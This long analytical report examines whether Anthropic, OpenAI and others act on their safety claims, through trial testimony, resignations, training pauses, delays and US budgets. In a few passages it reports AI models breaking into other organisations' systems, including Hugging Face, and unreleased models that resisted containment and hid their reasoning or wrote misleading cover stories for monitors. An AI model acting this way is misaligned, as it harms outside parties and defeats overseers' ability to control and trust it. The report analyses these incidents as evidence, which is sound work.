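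- Amodei published a long essay the same day that called for regulation of the whole industry. Rules that slowed every developer would cost Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and might protect its position.
- The company also said it was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models, about 2 percent of its staff, to work such as alignment and security. Investors reacted to the whole package and not only to the delay.
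- A price at the opening bell can reverse by the afternoon.

Economists normally use an event study to test whether an announcement moved a share price. They estimate from past trading how the share usually follows the market, subtract the movement expected on the day, and check whether the remainder is unusually large. They prefer to have at least a hundred days of trading data. Anthropic's shares had traded for six days before the announcement, which was too few to judge how unusual a 7 percent move was for them.

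Even a clean result would cover only a short delay by a company with a lot of cash. Shareholders may welcome six weeks of caution as a sign of competent management but revolt at six months of it. The prospectus may also have led them to expect less caution. Mowshowitz had read it as a sign that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, the company delayed a training run on its own.

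Investors' reactions to bad safety news would be at least as informative as their reactions to good news, but there are almost no cases to study. OpenAI has no public share price, so there was none to fall when its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had none when it reported that Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Google and Meta have long been listed, but so much of their revenue comes from advertising that the effect of a late safety report would be hard to see in their share prices. Mowshowitz gives one rough comparison from before Anthropic's listing. When the company's third-quarter revenue was lower than some had hoped, prediction-market estimates of its value fell by about 4 percent.

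## What insiders and internal records show

Shareholders and auditors mostly see what a company chooses to publish. Employees also see the arguments before a release, and some have described them under oath, in resignation letters or to reporters. Sworn testimony and documents written at the time are the strongest of this evidence, because lying under oath is a crime and nobody can adjust an old memo to fit what happened later. An anonymous source risks less, and readers can't tell what the source might gain.

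### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and now runs a rival developer, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed the company's non-profit mission. According to Fortune (2026), the court had to decide whether the defendants' early exchanges with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether they breached it when they restructured the company.

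The court answered neither question because it found that Musk had sued too late. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to reach that finding. The judge adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, according to Michigan Public (2026). The testimony is more informative than the verdict, which doesn't establish whether OpenAI put profit before its mission.

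OpenAI has an internal deployment safety board that reviews new models before release. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. According to TokenFeed, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel (TechYes, 2026), and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

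If Murati is right, the review was more than a formality, but it went ahead on this occasion because one executive checked what another had told her. Her testimony gives the conduct claim some support, since a chief executive who valued the review would be unlikely to try to avoid it. But Altman may simply have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati described her criticism of him as "completely management related", so she was not accusing him of indifference to safety.

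OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had himself wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both points may be true, but they concern Musk's motives and don't address what Murati said.

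The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered three other witnesses, including Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to restrain the business, which it couldn't do without reliable information. Another witness, Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's preparations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), said she had watched OpenAI turn from research towards commercial products.

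The third, the law professor David Schizer, had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 as an expert for Musk's side. He said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and lied about it. But Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that Altman did this with GPT-4 Turbo, so his opinion isn't evidence that it happened. If Murati was referring to GPT-4 Turbo, her account contradicts the assumption that nobody reviewed it.

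OpenAI's lawyer defended the company's commercial turn while cross-examining Schizer. He pointed out that the non-profit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether OpenAI couldn't pursue any part of its mission for lack of money. Schizer replied that it could have had more. This is a fair defence of raising money, but it doesn't show how much of the money goes to safety.

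### Memos from inside OpenAI

Shortly before the trial, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Their material included memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and notes Dario Amodei took while working there. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Tech Brew, they allege that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to the safety commitments he championed in public.

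OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee that did safety reviews of GPT-4 and approved changes to it. In the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

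The episode shows that the board got wrong information about safety approvals. It is better evidence than a general complaint about character because a director was able to check whether a committee had approved the changes. It does not show whether Altman knew the information was wrong, or whether the two unapproved enhancements were dangerous.

Most of the people behind these accounts have something to gain or a reason to resent Altman. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all went on to run competing AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after trying to remove him. Still, Amodei took his notes before he had his own company, and Sutskever testified that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. People with such different interests also seem unlikely to have invented the same fault. Altman replied to the investigation in a blog post, according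 to AIDirectory.

The accounts agree in accusing Altman of dishonesty towards colleagues, which isn't the same as neglecting safety. A chief executive could mislead his board about a product launch or a share sale as well as a safety review. The accounts are most relevant to whether OpenAI's internal checks can work when they depend on what Altman tells the people running them.

### What people saw before they resigned

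Several researchers have publicly explained why they left their jobs. Their statements mix accounts of what they saw at work with predictions, and headlines usually feature the predictions.

| Person | Left | What they reported from inside | What they judged or predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | His team struggled for compute, and safety took second place to products | OpenAI was not on course to be ready for much stronger models |
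| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish | No frontier developer was ready for AGI |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, late 2024 | OpenAI dissolved her team | The mission would be difficult without such work |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside, with no examples | The world was in peril from several crises at once |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | No compromise on safety so far | Competition would force companies to cut corners |

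Leike's statement is the most useful of these. He co-led the Superalignment team and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint about compute matches what others told Fortune about OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. This was close to an admission, though he conceded no particular failure.

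Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, said that no developer was ready, and added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He and Campbell both worked on AGI readiness, and OpenAI dissolved their team around the time they left. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that the company also dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026. Including Superalignment, OpenAI had then dissolved three teams with a long-term brief in 21 months. A company can dissolve a team and continue its work elsewhere, and OpenAI offered many of the people other jobs. But the work then competes with the new team's other tasks, and Campbell found no opening that let her continue hers.

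Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. Axios' *AI+* (2026) noted that he left partly to write poetry. His observation could apply to almost any workplace, and he named no decision in his letter that an outsider could investigate.

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached over 100 million people overnight. New York's city council speaker then asked him to testify (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

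Yet Coxon accused Anthropic of very little. He had worked at the two companies for three years in total, but at Anthropic for only the last four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Armstrong and colleagues' race model makes the same prediction, and Coxon's experience adds little to it. He did observe an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pressing ahead, which outsiders could not have seen.

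Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to say this. Staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months too early. He still has shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too. Resigning at a financial loss is evidence that he believes what he says, but it can't show that he is right about the future.

### Private fear and public statements

Coxon also reported that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but sound calmer in the press. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on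 overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Critics call such warnings hype, meant to raise the companies' value and to invite rules that would favour the biggest developers. That explanation is less plausible for Coxon, who had just given up his stake, than for a company press release. If concern about safety were only for show, it should be stronger in public than in private, but these three describe it as stronger in private. They could be wrong about their colleagues, but their accounts are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim.

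The same accounts do not refute the claim about conduct. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). People can fear what they are building and still build it as fast as they can, as the teams in a race model do.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

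The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) described it a few days later. Even if every signer had worked at one of the four companies in Olson's count of safety staff, they would have been at most 12 percent of those companies' employees, and some worked at Meta and smaller companies. The other employees may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or preferred not to sign open letters.

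The letter is weak evidence of dissent because the bosses signed it too, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also supported it in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. An employee risks nothing by signing what the chief executive has signed. The letter does show that concern extends well beyond the safety teams, since the signers far outnumber the safety staff Olson counted.

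In another letter, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how AI may be used, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signers wanted their employers to turn down business, and asking a manager for that is harder than saying the government should prepare for the future.

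### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight anonymous sources familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which was due out in April 2025. The sources blamed pressure to release models quickly.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable way to speed up existing tests, because nothing is lost if a machine puts 10,000 known questions to a model overnight rather than over three weeks. It is less suited to finding dangers nobody has thought of yet. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months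 into the work, so they would not have been found in a one-week test.

This report is more credible than most anonymous ones. The sources described something they had seen, OpenAI confirmed that testing took less time, and METR, an outside evaluator, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. The dispute is about whether shorter tests are worse. OpenAI could help settle it by publishing how many serious problems its testers find in each week of work. If they found almost nothing after the first few days, the company would have a good case for shorter tests.

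### Fears about unreleased models

In November 2026 more than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

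The sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees with direct knowledge also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. This is a prediction, and the article gives no case in which executives had released a model that staff considered too dangerous.

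OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so had downsides. It said it had already delayed training a model to allow for more security. Six days later, it announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models. So far Anthropic has not done what these employees feared, but a few days is too short to prove them wrong.

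Several sources also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that the most senior people worry most. Marks may have meant senior researchers, the sources may have judged executives by their actions rather than their feelings, or the sources and Marks may know different executives. The phrase "many employees" is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees and two dozen people could not know what most of them think.

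### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in public are not a random sample of staff. Suppose that Northmere, the invented company, has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them think it is reckless. In one year, 20 of those 100 leave, as do 45 of the other 900. People who think the company is reckless then make up 31 percent of leavers, compared with 10 percent of the original staff. If 10 of those 20 leavers post publicly about the company, and one of the other 45 does, ten of the eleven public statements will be damning.

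People who stay have a financial reason to keep quiet, because their shares lose value if the public comes to distrust the company. At Anthropic the average stake is worth millions of dollars. Contracts can also keep former staff quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

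A more recent dispute could also discourage staff from speaking up. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, saying they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They replied that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Any employer might fire people for mishandling secrets, and outsiders can't check whether these three did. But colleagues who can't check either may say less. Hubinger and Marks did speak openly while working at Anthropic, though Hubinger also praised the company's efforts, so his statement is only weak evidence that it tolerates criticism.

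These biases run in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, though a survey of current staff could show it. The closest thing to such a survey is a 2024 report commissioned by the American government. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), it found significant concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. The report relied on people willing to talk, so it has the same problem as the resignations.

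No survey of a random sample of staff at a frontier developer appears to be public. Anonymous answers from just 300 randomly chosen Anthropic employees would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The questions should be about things employees have seen, such as whether the company has ever released a model over its testers' objections, because asking about the odds of extinction would mostly produce more predictions.

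## When companies have paid a price for caution

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. But in 2026 both companies gave up time, revenue or government business, citing safety. These decisions are the best evidence against the view that safety statements are only public relations. The strength of that evidence depends on what a company gave up, whether it could easily reverse the decision, and whether outsiders could check it. The evidence is weaker if the company gained as much as it gave up.

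### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The two later fell out over whether the military could use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Nolan reports. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

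Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its position and violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic's limits were wise or its motives good. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

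At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic earns the contract's $200 million in little more than a day. But the company was much smaller in February, and it also lost the rest of the federal government as a customer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and its total loss is unknown.

Most sacrifices by AI companies are known only from the companies themselves, but here the other side in the dispute confirms that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and suffered for it. Anthropic could probably have ended the dispute by accepting those terms, yet eight months later it was still in court. That makes this the hardest case to dismiss as publicity. However, the refusal concerned what a customer may do with existing models, and a company can refuse to let customers use its models for surveillance while still building stronger ones as fast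 as it can.

### Models held back from the public

AI companies withheld models before they had much to sell. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the largest version until November because it feared misuse. The delay lost OpenAI almost no revenue, because it had no commercial product at the time, and the decision drew a lot of press coverage.

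Anthropic gave up more in 2022. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and became the best-known AI company in the world, which Anthropic might otherwise have been. But hardly anyone knew in the spring how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did, and only the expected loss is evidence of its intentions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says more generally that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

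Companies can also restrict who may use a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic released the same model in two forms in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Restricting access costs Anthropic much less than withholding the model, because it can still sell Fable to everyone else. It loses some customers who dislike the refusals or can't get approval, but it may also gain some, since a security firm has good reason to pay for a tool that attackers can't easily buy. Restricted access can reduce harm and still be an ordinary way to sell a premium product, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice for safety.

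### OpenAI's paused training

In early August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

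On 18 August OpenAI went further and disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. Heath (2026) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

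The pause came at a bad time for the business. Liu (2026) reports in Yicai's Chinese-language *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter.

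The growth rate gives a rough upper estimate of what the pause cost. If all of OpenAI's growth depended on new models and every later release came two weeks late, its revenue would be about 2.5 percent lower, or $170 million a quarter. A ten-week delay would cost about 12 percent, or $800 million a quarter. Altman said the pause would affect later releases but not the next one, so the losses would not begin immediately.

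A written rule took effect when it was inconvenient, and OpenAI slowed down. This counts against the conduct claim, that safety statements change nothing. Yang's Chinese-language *OpenAI continues to pause frontier model training* cites Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began revising the framework.

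OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and Yang reports that its researchers took about a week to notice. Pachocki admitted that the company had tools that could have detected the models' intentions but had not used them in that test because it had underestimated the models. A second break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws, so even a company that cared only about itself might have paused to fix its test environments.

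Liu also quotes sceptics who suspected marketing, or worried that AI companies would start blaming safety when a training run went badly. The second explanation doesn't fit Astra well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated it the first of the company's models to reach the Critical level, and users later found it impressive. For the largest planned run, outsiders have only OpenAI's word. They also had to trust its judgement on when training was safe again. By 23 October, OpenAI had published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which discussed resuming frontier training. The company had built offline test environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

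### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman also gave safety as a reason for not selling shares to the public in 2026. In an interview on 11 September, he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

This is much weaker evidence than the training pause. Ma notes that The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting until 2027 to go public. A top consideration then was the listing of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had risen sharply and then quickly fallen. Waiting also meant OpenAI did not have to explain its losses in a prospectus while investors compared it with Anthropic.

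By staying private, OpenAI may still have given up a chance to raise a great deal of money, as Anthropic did when it listed in November. Altman's best argument was that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions that aren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. Staying private makes such decisions easier, but that only matters if OpenAI makes them.

### The September calls to slow down

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. By 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the speed of development, and that the United States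 seek agreements with China.

Altman and Musk soon agreed in public that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, without waiting for anyone else. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Agreeing that everyone should slow down requires almost no sacrifice. Even the teams that cut corners on safety in Armstrong and colleagues' race model would sincerely agree to it. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The companies' subsequent actions are better evidence of their priorities.

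| Company | What its leader proposed or supported | What followed by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators and a slower pace | Evaluators started work; it delayed a training run |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators and a slower pace | It backed a bill to require evaluators, prepared to resume frontier training, and proposed shared limits |
| Google | An industry body to test models, proposed in July | Talks with Anthropic and OpenAI about such a body |
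| xAI | A slower pace, and rivals testing each other's models | It signed the White House accord |

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks about a testing body had begun before September, so the calls to slow down did not cause them. OpenAI was preparing to resume frontier training six weeks after Altman endorsed a slower pace. This was consistent with its August statement, which tied the pause to better safeguards, but Altman's endorsement doesn't seem to have lengthened the pause.

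Evaluators inside a company could make a broken promise much harder to hide. Miranda Bogen, who directs a governance laboratory at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to hear about the failures they find, and the company must be obliged to fix them.

Pachocki later proposed that developers agree not to train models past certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI better. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would help but that companies could get around it. A model that never used the letter Z, for example, would predict text badly but could still be extremely capable. The proposal requires nothing of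 OpenAI until other developers agree to it.

### Anthropic's measures in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had chosen on its own to delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news in Axios, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement.

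Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. The earlier estimate of the possible loss of revenue ranges from hundreds of millions of dollars to a few billion.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. It described this as an experiment, so it can stop without breaking the promise. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

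The release pause began only three weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. A company with a new model on sale gives up little by not releasing another immediately, so Anthropic gave up little at first but will give up more as competitors release new models. The training delay was probably the larger sacrifice, though Anthropic had just raised enough money to afford it.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, found the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a far more dangerous level, in which case the waits would total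 84 days.

### Why a costly delay can change little

A delay costs a company money if its customers leave, but it helps the world only if it postpones danger or leaves people better prepared. Suppose Northmere, the invented company, would build a dangerous model on 1 June and its closest rival would build one on 20 June. If Northmere delayed by six weeks, it would build its model on 13 July, but the world would gain only the 19 days before the rival built one. If the rival had been ahead from the start, the world would gain no time, though Northmere could lose the same customers.

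A delay can also have little effect within the company. While Anthropic waits to start pretraining, its researchers can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments with help from its existing models. The big run that begins in January will benefit from what they learn in the meantime.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

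The 14-day wait delays a company more if it applies to every new model, because the lost time accumulates. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study waits of different lengths. They explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The largest effect in the table comes from the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) to limit the share of compute that companies use for capability work.

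| Measure | Milestone it would postpone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
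| 15 percent cap on compute for capability work | Very rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The milestones differ, so the delays aren't exactly comparable, and the estimates aren't independent of each other. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to consider six weeks enough. But Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's own argument from September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and neither of Anthropic's measures comes close to that.

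A delay can have benefits besides postponing dangerous AI. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let a foreign government steal the model, the delay will have been valuable even if dangerous AI arrives only two days later. The estimate also leaves out any influence the delay has on other companies.

Conversely, Larsen and Dean's proposal shows that a measure could have a large effect at a modest immediate cost. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. If enough customers were waiting, its revenue could rise at first. It would lose out later, when rivals that had kept up their research overtook it. A cap on capability research therefore makes more sense if it applies to every company.

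### Reputation and rivals

Critics often say Amodei warns about AI to protect his company's market position or slow its competitors. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* describes and rejects this view. For each of the main cases, the table covers both parts of the criticism and who can check them.

| Decision | Who outside could check it | What the company gained | Effect on rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
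| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | The government and the courts | Respect from staff and recruits | They could take the work |
| Limiting access to Mythos | Applicants | Possibly better-paying customers | Little |
| OpenAI's training pause | Nobody, in any detail | Less risk of another break-in | They could catch up |
| OpenAI's postponed listing | Anyone | Time to improve its finances | Anthropic could list first |
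| Anthropic's training delay | Perhaps its evaluators | Reputation and political influence | They could catch up |

The idea that caution is meant to slow rivals explains none of these decisions well, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time. It better explains the calls for common rules. If every company slowed equally, their ranking would stay the same, which would suit a leader like Anthropic. But OpenAI was well behind Anthropic in revenue when Altman backed a slower pace, so he had less to gain from keeping that ranking.

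Anthropic's November measures are harder to judge, because Amodei announced them together with proposals for a law that would also bind its competitors. Losing six weeks could be worthwhile for Anthropic if it helped persuade Congress to slow everyone else. The delay could still be sincere, since someone who believed that the whole industry was moving too fast would do the same.

Reputation is a better explanation, and Amodei acknowledges it openly. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice too. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it sometimes works with customers as well. On this theory, a good reputation spreads caution from one company to others, so Anthropic's benefit from it doesn't prove that its motive is false.

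Even if the companies acted only to protect their reputations, the simplest version of the conduct claim would still be false, because training runs started later and a government customer didn't get the terms it wanted. Motive would matter most if caution became unpopular or much more expensive. Anthropic could face that situation in January if its security still falls short of its own standard and a rival has just released a much better model.

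## What governments say, fund and enact

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. Only governments can impose such rules, and they too say that AI safety matters to them. Outsiders can check a government's claims more easily than a company's, because governments publish their budgets and laws. But a government can pass a strict law while spending little on safety, or fund a large safety institute without giving it any powers.

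### American budgets

The main American body for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards for industry. In a letter about the next budget, US House members (2026) put CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, at $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. Gates and Szakal (2026) put it at $11 million in *NIST Budget Update*. OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute about every two hours in 2026.

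The Department of Energy runs many of the government's largest research computers. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $889 million for AI in fiscal 2026, about 80 times CAISI's budget. President Trump's fiscal 2027 request would raise the department's AI funding to $1.97 billion and CAISI's budget to $28 million, a slightly larger percentage increase for CAISI.

The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28 percent, excluding projects that Congress added. It would also cut about $707 million from the main civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The line of the Energy Department's AI funding that includes work against hostile uses of AI would shrink by 30 percent.

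Not all of CAISI's $28 million would go to safety work, either. Gates and Szakal's plan for the money includes tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

Other requests are far larger. The Pentagon's group for autonomous systems had $226 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, and much of the money would go to drones rather than AI models. In July 2026, the administration committed more than $5 billion to using AI in science, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

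The official figures for federal AI research, however, don't suggest that the government is spending heavily on capability. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) estimates the total at $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025, while the president requested $2.8 billion for 2026, a third less. The council explains that agencies tend to spend more than presidents request in high-priority areas, and that they were also looking for savings.

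The council's total includes some safety work, such as research on AI security and on ways to test AI, but the council gives no figure for that part. The total is also uncertain. For fiscal 2025, the council attributes about $646 million of AI research to the Energy Department, while the department counts $769 million in AI money, including the commercial AI tools it buys for its staff.

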